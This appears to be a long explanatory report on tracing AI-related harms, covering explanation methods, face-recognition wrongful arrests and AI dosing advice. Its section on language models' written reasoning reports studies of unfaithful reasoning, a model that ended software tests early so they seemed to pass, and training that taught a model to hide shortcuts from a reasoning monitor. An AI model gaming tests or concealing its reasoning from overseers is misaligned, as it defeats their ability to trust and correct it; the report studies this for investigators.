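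Attribution shares are also a poor guide to repairs. Correcting the kidney value alone would have lowered the dose by 80 mg, from 200 to 120, although its share is 70. The shares also do not show how to split the blame between the two inputs, because the same scanner misread both. Sarpong and Commey list several overstatements from published research, including the claim that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its share. They argue that causal claims about the world need a causal model of it, which attribution does not supply.

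### When explanation methods disagree

Even experts who use these tools regularly struggle with conflicting results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American companies, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy made refusal more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

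By 2026 there was a procedure for investigating disagreements between attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey argue that many of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. They would first check that both methods explain the same output and group the inputs in the same way, then compare reference values and the treatment of missing inputs, and then measure how much of the gap comes from sampling error. They would count only the remaining gap as a real disagreement. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a short list of reasonable demands at once, so a better method won't eliminate the problem.

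That is useful to engineers, who can agree on a reference. In a dispute, each side can choose the reference that favours it and still calculate the shares honestly. An inquiry should therefore choose the reference before anyone sees the results.

### Saliency maps

For images, explanation methods usually produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered most to the output. The simplest kind measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Grad-CAM, another popular kind, highlights larger regions using signals from one of the network's late layers.

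A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a lot under either test. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps from the randomised network. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training.

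*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the weight test depend on the images and the task, so the earlier verdicts on particular methods were less final than they looked. Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures held several objects and only one of them determined the label. The test is still worth running on the system under investigation, but passing it is only a minimum requirement.

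In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They tested the networks on images from that hospital, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi, covering more than 300,000 decisions per network. Grad-CAM passed the weight test for both networks. Yet on a set of findings that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct area at most 57.5 per cent of the time, against 88.8 per cent for the radiologists.

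The researchers then tested whether the maps could help detect wrong diagnoses. Between 47 and 66 per cent of the findings that the networks flagged were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect. They used how strongly each map concentrated on the chest as an error detector, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. For one network at the original hospital, this detector scored 0.484, while the network's own confidence, measured by how far its output lay from the decision threshold, scored 0.646. Adding the maps to a detector based on confidence could have raised its score by no more than about 0.011 at any site. On the Hanoi images, adding them made the detector for one network worse, because sensible-looking maps there tended to accompany wrong answers.

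This is strong evidence that a sensible-looking map is not a reliable sign of a correct diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about whether a map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the network relied on. If a network had learned to recognise a hospital's label in the corner of its X-rays, a faithful map would highlight the label and look absurd. An absurd map can therefore give an investigator a good lead, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) points out that visual inspection cannot establish whether a map is faithful.

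To check whether a network relies on part of an image, researchers can change that part and run the network again. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), a study of mammograms, fills in a suspected tumour using the surrounding tissue and measures how far the network's score falls. It repeats this for up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. If the score falls further for the tumour, the network relies on it more than on random tissue. A plain black patch would be a worse test because the score may fall simply because the image is unlike any the network was trained on.

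### Models simple enough to read

The best-known argument for readable models comes from an American research project in the 1990s. It trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model, a set of readable rules, rated patients with asthma as low risk. In the records, these patients did do better than others, because hospitals knew pneumonia was dangerous for them and often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of this prediction would have denied them the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

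A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the team decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. They used a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, and they included a few terms for pairs of inputs. Doctors could see the asthma term and correct it, and the model was about as accurate as the opaque ones the team compared it with.

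The doctors knew from their work, not from the model, why asthma seemed to protect people. With a readable model, an investigator can see what the program does with an input, but someone who knows the subject still has to recognise that it makes no sense. *Dead Salmons* nevertheless cites the case as an example of interpretability exposing a critical failure.

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model itself, so any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and nobody knows which. She also denied that readable models are usually less accurate when the inputs are meaningful items such as age or test results.

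Later work has strengthened her first argument, since the findings on X-ray maps, shifting SHAP shares and randomised networks all show that explanations can fail to reflect the models they are supposed to explain. Whether her argument about accuracy holds depends more on the task. A dosing program with ten numerical inputs could well be readable, and if it isn't, its buyer should ask why. Krishna and colleagues note that deep networks are often more accurate than simpler models, and a program that recognises pedestrians from millions of pixels has no short list of meaningful inputs to start from. London's objection, that using a less accurate model leads to more deaths, is therefore strongest for images and weakest for short tables of patient data.

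### Looking inside the network

Investigators with access to the weights can also study the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A common tool is a probe, a small classifier used to predict some property from those numbers. In a case like the Tempe crash, a probe might test whether the perception network's internal values distinguished people from vehicles even when the final class was "other". *Dead Salmons* stresses that a probe detects information whether or not the network uses it. Probes have even extracted information from randomised networks.

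Sparse autoencoders re-express a network's internal values as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match an idea people recognise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. On real networks, versions with partly random features did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features seemed and 0.73 against 0.72 for how useful they were for editing the network's behaviour. An investigator who found a feature labelled "pedestrian" therefore could not rely much on the label.

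Interventions give better evidence. The investigator switches off part of the network, or replaces its values with those from another run, and checks whether the output changes. A change shows that the part had an effect under those conditions, but a part may still have mattered if nothing changes, because other parts of a large network can compensate for it. The two dosing errors raised the same problem, with far fewer possible causes to consider. *Dead Salmons* reports that exhaustive studies of small networks have found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour.

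### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is also an output of the model, and the steps in it may not be the ones that produced the answer. If such a model recommended a dose, the log might contain several pages of reasoning, and a court would be tempted to treat them as testimony about how the model chose the dose.

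Researchers test whether a model's account of its reasoning is faithful by asking it a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so a faithful account should mention the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reported such tests on models including the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That model mentioned the hint only about one time in four on average, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

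How often a model acknowledges that a hint influenced its answer varies a great deal with the model and the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, against 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A high rate for one kind of hint is therefore weak evidence of a high rate for another. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints.

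Written reasoning can still be useful for detecting misconduct. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that they seemed to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of this cheating, while one also given its reasoning caught 95 per cent.

Training can destroy that advantage. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26 per cent, while cheating-related vocabulary in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable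 run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This was a small run and not part of any production model, but it gives investigators a reason to ask a manufacturer whether training ever rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

Future logs may also contain less of a model's reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual step-by-step thinking. When a model works in internal numbers instead of text, investigators have no written record of that work to read.

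When a model writes out its reasoning, the best way to check whether its answer depends on that reasoning is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes a study that did this with Claude models by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If a written step gives a kidney value of 80 and changing it to 50 leaves the dose at 200 mg, the model probably did not get the dose from that step.

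### What each method can support in an inquiry

A finding is most useful when the other side's expert can repeat it. Rerunning the model with altered inputs meets that standard best, provided both sides have the same version of the model. Saliency maps, internal features and written reasoning are better for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test by experiment. For each method, the table gives a statement that an expert could reasonably sign and what else the inquiry would need before relying on that statement.

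| Method | A statement it could support | What else the inquiry needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun or counterfactual | "With the correct kidney value, this version recommends 120 mg instead of 200." | Proof that the unaltered rerun matches the incident; tests of combined changes |
| Shapley shares | "Compared with the correct chart, the kidney error accounts for 70 of the extra 100 mg." | The reference values, how the data were prepared, and the spread over repeated runs |
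| Saliency map | "The network may be relying on the label in the corner of the X-ray." | Reruns with the label filled in, and with other regions filled in for comparison |
| Readable model | "The program lowers the risk score when the patient has asthma." | A medical explanation of the pattern in the records |
| Internal inspection | "The network's internal values distinguish people from vehicles." | The same analysis on a randomised network; an intervention that changes the output |
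| Written reasoning | "The text cites a kidney value of 80." | The input log, and reruns with that value changed in the input and in the text |

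## Tracing a wrongful arrest back to a face recognition match

Police use face recognition to identify an unknown face, often one from a security camera. In the wrongful arrests known so far, detectives either did not check the person the software suggested or did so poorly. Often a witness then picked out the same lookalike, which seemed to confirm the mistaken match.

### From a camera image to a list of names

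A search starts with the probe image, a picture of the unknown person, which may be a video frame or a photograph from social media. Low resolution, shadows and a face turned away from the camera give the software less facial detail to compare. An operator may also crop, brighten or otherwise edit the picture before the search, so the software compares the edited face.

A neural network converts the face into a template, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Its developers trained it on photographs of known people, so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not. No single number stands for the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The software compares the probe's template, a, with the template b of every photograph in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driving-licence pictures. A common measure of similarity is

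s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as directions in space, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

Some products convert the result into a percentage, which is easy to misread. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested after a face search, is suing with help from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) points out that a score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance that two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many faces the software searched and whether the culprit's was among them, which the score does not reflect.

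The software can discard every face that scores below a threshold. A higher threshold removes more innocent people from the results but misses more culprits. Police systems often return a fixed number of the closest faces instead, whatever their scores, so a search produces a candidate list even when the culprit is not in the gallery. An examiner then decides which face, if any, to pass to the detective, but the ACLU puts the average error rate of professional examiners on simulated searches at about 30 per cent.

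### How many candidates are innocent

Suppose a gallery holds one photograph each of 10 million people. The police set a threshold at which the software wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons between different people. There is a 50 per cent chance that the culprit is in the gallery, and if so, a 90 per cent chance that the software returns the right photograph.

- Expected false candidates: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10
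- Expected true candidates: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- True share of all candidates: 0.45 / (10 + 0.45) ≈ 4 per cent

Even with a false match rate of one in a million, about 96 per cent of the people on these lists would be innocent. The table shows the results under different assumptions, with the same gallery and 90 per cent hit rate.

| False match rate per comparison | Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | Expected false candidates | Expected true candidates | True share |
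|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 10 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 1 in 10 million | 50% | 1 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 1 in 100 million | 50% | 0.1 | 0.45 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 million | 5% | 0.1 | 0.045 | 31% |

The last row matters because detectives rarely know whether the culprit is in the gallery. If the thief came from another country, even very accurate software may return only innocent people. If police arrested everyone on the lists in the 82 per cent row, they would still arrest about one innocent person for every four or five culprits.

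A larger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also contains more lookalikes. FACES, a database that the sheriff of Pinellas County runs for police across Florida, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the ACLU. At the same threshold, searching that many images would produce nearly four times as many false candidates as searching the invented gallery.

### Accuracy in official tests

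The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. In 2018 it searched a gallery of about 12 million people. When the person was in the gallery, the best algorithms missed them in about 0.2 per cent of searches, down from 4 per cent in 2014. Those searches mostly used good photographs. In a 2020 analysis of NIST's results by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, one leading algorithm's error rate rose from 0.1 per cent on good mugshots to 9.3 per cent on pictures of people "in the wild".

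NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences covered 189 algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In searches of a gallery, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. In the table above, a tenfold rise in the false match rate lowers the share of matches that are correct from 82 to 31 per cent.

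These figures are years old and the software has improved, so an inquiry should look up NIST's latest result for the version the police used. Even that result describes only the algorithm under test conditions and does not account for the operator's edits, the examiner's choice or what the detective did next.

### Why a line-up can repeat the mistake

A detective who gets a name from a search will often show a witness that person's photograph among five "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. If the witness picks the suspect, that is not independent evidence, because the software selected the suspect from millions of people for looking like the person in the footage. Police choose the fillers to look like the suspect, so the fillers resemble the culprit less closely. Even a witness who remembers the culprit accurately may therefore pick an innocent suspect.

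A witness's choice in a line-up is weaker evidence if police found the suspect through face recognition, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the suspect has a 4 per cent chance of being guilty before the line-up, and a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time. If police found the suspect through a phone record, an innocent suspect has no special resemblance to the culprit, and the witness picks them 5 per cent of the time. A pick is then 12 times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt to about 33 per cent. If police found the suspect through face recognition, an innocent suspect probably looks like the culprit, and the witness might pick them 40 per cent of the time. A pick is then only one and a half times as likely if the suspect is guilty, and it raises the chance of guilt to about 6 per cent.

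The ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness picked the lookalike from a set of photographs. In others, including those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer compared the faces and accepted the match. An error rate can't be calculated from these 15 cases, because nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person, or how many innocent people never learned that software had picked them out.

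### Robert Williams and Detroit's new rules

In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A face recognition search using a frame from the shop's video returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams. The contractor had watched the video but had not seen the theft, so the line-up amounted to a second comparison of the video with Williams's photograph. Officers arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

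Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and follow binding rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based on a face search alone, or on a face search followed by a line-up. They may not hold the line-up until they have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The settlement also requires training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which officers used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

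The restriction on line-ups is the most useful of these rules because it makes detectives look first for evidence that does not depend on appearance, such as a phone's location or a bank card payment. Such evidence is much less likely to implicate an innocent lookalike.

### Robert Dillon's arrest step by step

Dillon's lawsuit is detailed enough to trace an error through nearly every stage. The account below is his side's, although the complaint quotes police notes and the warrant for some of the main points.

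Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day, an officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was small, partly in shadow and turned from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe police searched with these photographs instead of frames exported from the video. Photographing the screen would have added glare and distorted colours to an already poor picture.

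A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search. The investigating officer, Scott O'Connell, wrote in the case notes that it had revealed "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. According to the complaint, O'Connell never asked how many other candidates there were or how they had scored.

O'Connell already had a good reason to doubt the result. The restaurant's manager had told him that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. Dillon says that O'Connell phoned him, and that he denied ever having been to Jacksonville Beach and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. On 10 January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. She had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man told the girl. Police never showed the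 girl any photographs.

Two days later, an analyst checked licence-plate cameras for Dillon's two vehicles. No camera in the county had recorded either one on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. This is weak evidence by itself, since cameras do not cover every road and he could have used another car. Dillon's home was 300 miles away, which is much stronger evidence because the man was said to be a "regular customer". Dillon's lawyers also believe that the man ordered online or through an app, which would have left an account or payment record, and that police never asked for it.

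O'Connell applied for a warrant on 31 July, and a judge signed it the next day. The application cited the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice. It left out the plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. It also said the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which made the search and the line-up look like two sources that agreed.

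Police arrested Dillon that August and held him overnight. Prosecutors dropped the case weeks later, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), but he needed almost a year to clear his record. The Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff told ABC News they could not comment. The Pinellas sheriff, whom Dillon also sued at first, said that search results are "never 'matches'" and that the office's training made this clear. The sheriff blamed the officer who had treated a result as grounds for arrest. The amended complaint of July 2026 no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

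That reply is fair about the last step, but the officer got the phrase "93% match" from another police agency. The complaint alleges that the sergeant's email included no warning that the result was only a lead. Jacksonville Beach did have a written rule that results were "strictly investigative leads". According to the complaint, the rule did not cover how to follow up a lead, how to build a line-up around one or what to tell a judge.

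### What judges accept as corroboration

Angela Lipps's lawsuit also alleges that a detective left out facts. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks. US Marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent 108 days in jail there before her transfer to North Dakota. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been more than 1,200 miles away. Police could have looked for such records before her arrest.

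In September 2026 she sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck for $10 million. She alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not look like the woman in the footage, and that he did not disclose that the search had used the photograph on the fake ID. If the search did use that photograph, even a correct match would not show who had stood at the counter, because a fake ID can carry a third person's picture. The suit also alleges that police in neighbouring West Fargo had thought the result too weak to support charges by itself, and that Fargo had no policy or training on face searches. A court has yet to decide whether these claims are true.

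Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in 2024 after a face recognition match linked him to an attempt to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In a November 2026 ruling, Judge S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He saw "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective, Ryan Kilmer, had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. Kilmer may have left out a second candidate. The search also returned another man's Facebook profile, according to Uniting Now's newsletter post *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* (2026).

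Meredith also refused Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages claims unless they broke clearly established law. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling lets the suit continue, but Meredith did not find that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's account is true.

Porcha Woodruff lost a similar case in Detroit. A face search led police to put her photograph in a line-up, the victim of a carjacking picked it, and police arrested her in 2023. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed her suit against the officer because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, the level of suspicion that an arrest requires (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025). The judge also found that the officer had not immediately known of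 evidence that would have cleared her. Her lawyer planned to appeal.

The two rulings suggest that a line-up can supply the corroboration that a face recognition match alone lacks. That difference matters a great deal in law, but a line-up may add very little evidence when the software has picked the suspect. Detroit now bars arrests based only on a face search and a line-up, a rule it adopted after Woodruff's arrest. Indiana bars them too, according to the ACLU.

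In January 2025, a judge in Cleveland, Ohio, compared a face match to a tip from an anonymous informant, in a murder case described in Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. Prosecutors appealed. The comparison is good because a tip can be a sensible reason to start investigating someone, but a detective who only asks whether that person resembles the culprit has not checked the tip.

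Rules that merely call a match a lead have a poor record. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule, and according to Osorio's complaint, so did Kilmer's department. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated and requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but it leaves the percentage blank for each police agency to fill in. An accuracy requirement would not have prevented Dillon's arrest if the photograph was as bad as he says. A more useful rule would require the warrant application to list the evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's face, along with any evidence that the suspect is innocent.

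### What the defence may see

A defendant cannot challenge a face recognition match without knowing about it, and police may record only that a witness identified the suspect, leaving out the search. The New Jersey courts have dealt with this problem in detail.

In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for his face, found no match and offered to try again with a better picture. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York City police, who picked a different frame and returned Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then chose Arteaga's photograph from separate line-ups. One had not been there during the robbery, but she had watched the footage two or three times and thought she remembered the man from an earlier visit.

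Arteaga's lawyers asked for 13 items about the search. Prosecutors handed over two, mainly the matched photograph and the first ten candidates with their scores. The trial judge refused to order the rest, reasoning partly that the search had produced "nothing more than a photograph" and that the witnesses' choices had justified the arrest. Three appeal judges reversed that decision and ordered disclosure in the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). The defence had argued that a line-up is only as reliable as the method used to select the suspect. Arteaga himself may have gained little from the ruling. Route Fifty published *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) 14 months later.

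New Jersey's Supreme Court narrowed the rule in June 2026. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that the 13 items are not a checklist for every case. Prosecutors must identify the tools they used and disclose how they used them, which the court called the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. The defence must show why it needs source code or other trade secrets before it can obtain them.

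Miles's case shows why the basic records matter. A police report called the result a "positive match". Prosecutors disclosed two lists of candidates. One ranked Miles eighth out of ten, and the other had pictures of him in all of the top five places. The state police had no record of the request, so it was unclear who had run the searches. Prosecutors argued that an informant's information would have led them to Miles anyway, and said they would not use the search at trial. The state's association of police chiefs, NJSACOP (2025), also said that the search had played only a minimal role. That may be true, but the defence cannot test it without the records. The names of the other candidates might also point to another suspect.

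The following records would let the defence challenge most matches. Many were among Arteaga's 13 items, and the rest cover what happened before and after the search:

- The original footage, the probe image and every edited copy, with a list of the edits.
- The name and version of the software, its NIST results, and error rates for images of similar quality.
- The size of the gallery, where its photographs came from, the threshold, and what the scores mean.
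- The full candidate list in order, with every score.
- Every other search for the same suspect, including those that found nothing, such as the first one in Arteaga's case.
- The examiner's name, training, report and notes.
- A video of the line-up, the reason for choosing each filler, and whatever the witness had seen or heard beforehand.
- The warrant application, and any evidence in the police file that it left out.

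This list omits source code because the network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. It would be more useful to let a defence expert rerun the search on the same version of the software, first with the original probe image and then with a better frame from the video. If the suspect drops from first place to fortieth, a jury can understand that result without knowing how neural networks work.

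### Whether the software's reasons matter

Suppose an explanation method showed that the shape of Dillon's brow and jaw had produced most of his score. That would explain why he resembled the man in the restaurant, but it would not help anyone decide whether he had been there.

The ACLU argues that opacity makes automation bias worse, because an officer who reads "93% match" cannot judge what the figure is based on. This is partly right, but a heat map of Dillon's face would not have helped O'Connell much. He needed to know how many faces the software had searched, how the other candidates had scored, and how often such a result is wrong when the picture is this poor. The police can provide the first two without examining the network's inner workings, and testing can estimate the third.

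The reasons for a match matter to engineers who have to correct a network that responds to screen glare or confuses women from one ethnic group unusually often. A defence expert might also discover from them that an operator's edit to the image had created the resemblance, although rerunning the search with the unedited image would show this more directly.

A detective needs other evidence to tell whether a particular candidate is a false match, because even a well-tested error rate only describes how often the system is wrong overall. That evidence can reveal a mistake even if nobody knows what caused it. If phone records had placed Dillon in Fort Myers that night, they would have counted in his favour whether the cause was a bad photograph, a weak algorithm or an unlucky resemblance.

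## Tracing an incorrect drug or dose

A doctor and a pharmacist have usually both had a chance to catch any mistake before a patient takes a prescribed drug. When a wrong dose gets through, investigators must find out where the error started and why neither caught it. Some uses of AI keep both people in the process, while others remove one or both.

### From the medical record to the patient

In an invented case, a woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, has taken apixaban to prevent blood clots since she was 78. Her dose is 5 mg twice a day. The drug's US label recommends half that dose for patients with her condition who meet at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly.

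She is now 81 and her creatinine is 1.1. Her weight has fallen to 57 kg, but her chart still lists the 66 kg a nurse recorded 14 months ago. A program that advises her doctor therefore counts one criterion instead of two and suggests continuing with 5 mg. The doctor agrees, the pharmacist dispenses the tablets, and three weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach ulcer.

The program applied the rule correctly to an outdated weight, and it only repeated a prescription that had been right for years. The table shows where errors typically enter, what should catch them and which records would reveal them.

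| Step | Typical error | Check meant to catch it | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Old weight; kidney disease that another hospital diagnosed is missing | Staff weigh the patient and ask about new illnesses | Dated chart entries; the other hospital's results |
| Data sent to the software | Wrong unit; lost decimal point | Unit labels; limits on plausible values | The exact message the software received |
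| AI suggestion | Misread study; omitted drug interaction | A separate drug reference or interaction checker | Prompt, full output, cited papers, model version |
| Clinician | Accepts the suggestion without comparing it with the patient | Review before signing | What the screen showed; edits, overrides and notes |
| Pharmacist | Dispenses a dose that would suit most adults | Dose and interaction check; call to the prescriber | Pharmacy alerts, overrides and calls |
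| Patient | Takes old and new tablets together; ignores early bleeding | Counselling; follow-up tests | Label, refill dates, tablet count, blood tests |

Limits on plausible values catch some unit errors much better than others. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, and the woman's result in that unit is 97. If a program read this as 97 mg/dL, a simple limit would reject it as impossible. But if a scale sent her weight as 126 pounds and the program read it as 126 kilograms, the number would pass, because some adults weigh that much.

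Hospitals made such mistakes long before AI. In 2024, according to the medical education site CLOSLER, a hospital overlooked a decimal point and gave two-year-old De'Markus Page a fatal dose of potassium phosphate. A prescription may also be right at first and become wrong later. ProAssurance, a malpractice insurer, cites research in which most medication claims came from failures to monitor and manage a drug after it was prescribed.

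### Who is left to check

When software advises a doctor, the doctor still decides what to prescribe and a pharmacist still sees the prescription. Software that renews prescriptions under its own authority takes over the doctor's decision, but a pharmacist still sees the result. If a chatbot tells someone to take fewer of the tablets they already have, neither professional is involved, and the only records of the advice may be in the patient's account and on the company's servers.

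### Errors in advice to doctors

OpenEvidence is a search tool that answers clinicians' questions using medical literature. The company claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians actively use it. Jessica Bergsbaken, Paije Wilson and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested it with specific questions about drug treatment. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug and answered a question about managing miscarriage with research that did not apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a post by an association of Wisconsin health librarians, reports that earlier studies had largely overlooked errors in how the tool summarises its sources.

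A doctor can discover an invented study by searching for it, but a misread study is real, and citing it may make the answer look well supported. Investigators therefore have to save the answer and read the paper. The Wisconsin study shows that such errors happen, but not how often in practice, because it used a set of chosen questions.

NOHARM, a benchmark of potentially harmful medical advice, provides better evidence about how often errors occur. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Details were changed to protect patients' privacy. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 3 or less, or omitting one rated 7 or more, counted as an error. An error counted as severe only if all three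 physicians gave the action the most extreme rating.

The latest version of the paper reports tests from May and June 2026 on 20 language models and four specialised medical tools. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases, and the specialised tools did best. Even the worst system was safer than doing nothing, which would have been a severe error in 37 per cent of cases.

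More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, which are harder for investigators to spot than wrong advice because they don't appear in the text. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested another infusion, at a slower rate and with protective medicines, while GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. A reviewer can object to the slower infusion, but would see nothing wrong in an answer that advised cancelling the dose and left out the referral. To find omissions, an inquiry needs a list of what a good answer would contain, preferably written by specialists who do not know what happened to the patient.

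The benchmark probably overstates the danger of omissions somewhat. Its automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide anyway. It also tests dosing weakly, because an answer with the right drug and the wrong dose could earn half credit. Doximity reported in October 2026 that general-purpose models made many dosing errors and that its own dose-checking tool did better (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). But Doximity sells that tool, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

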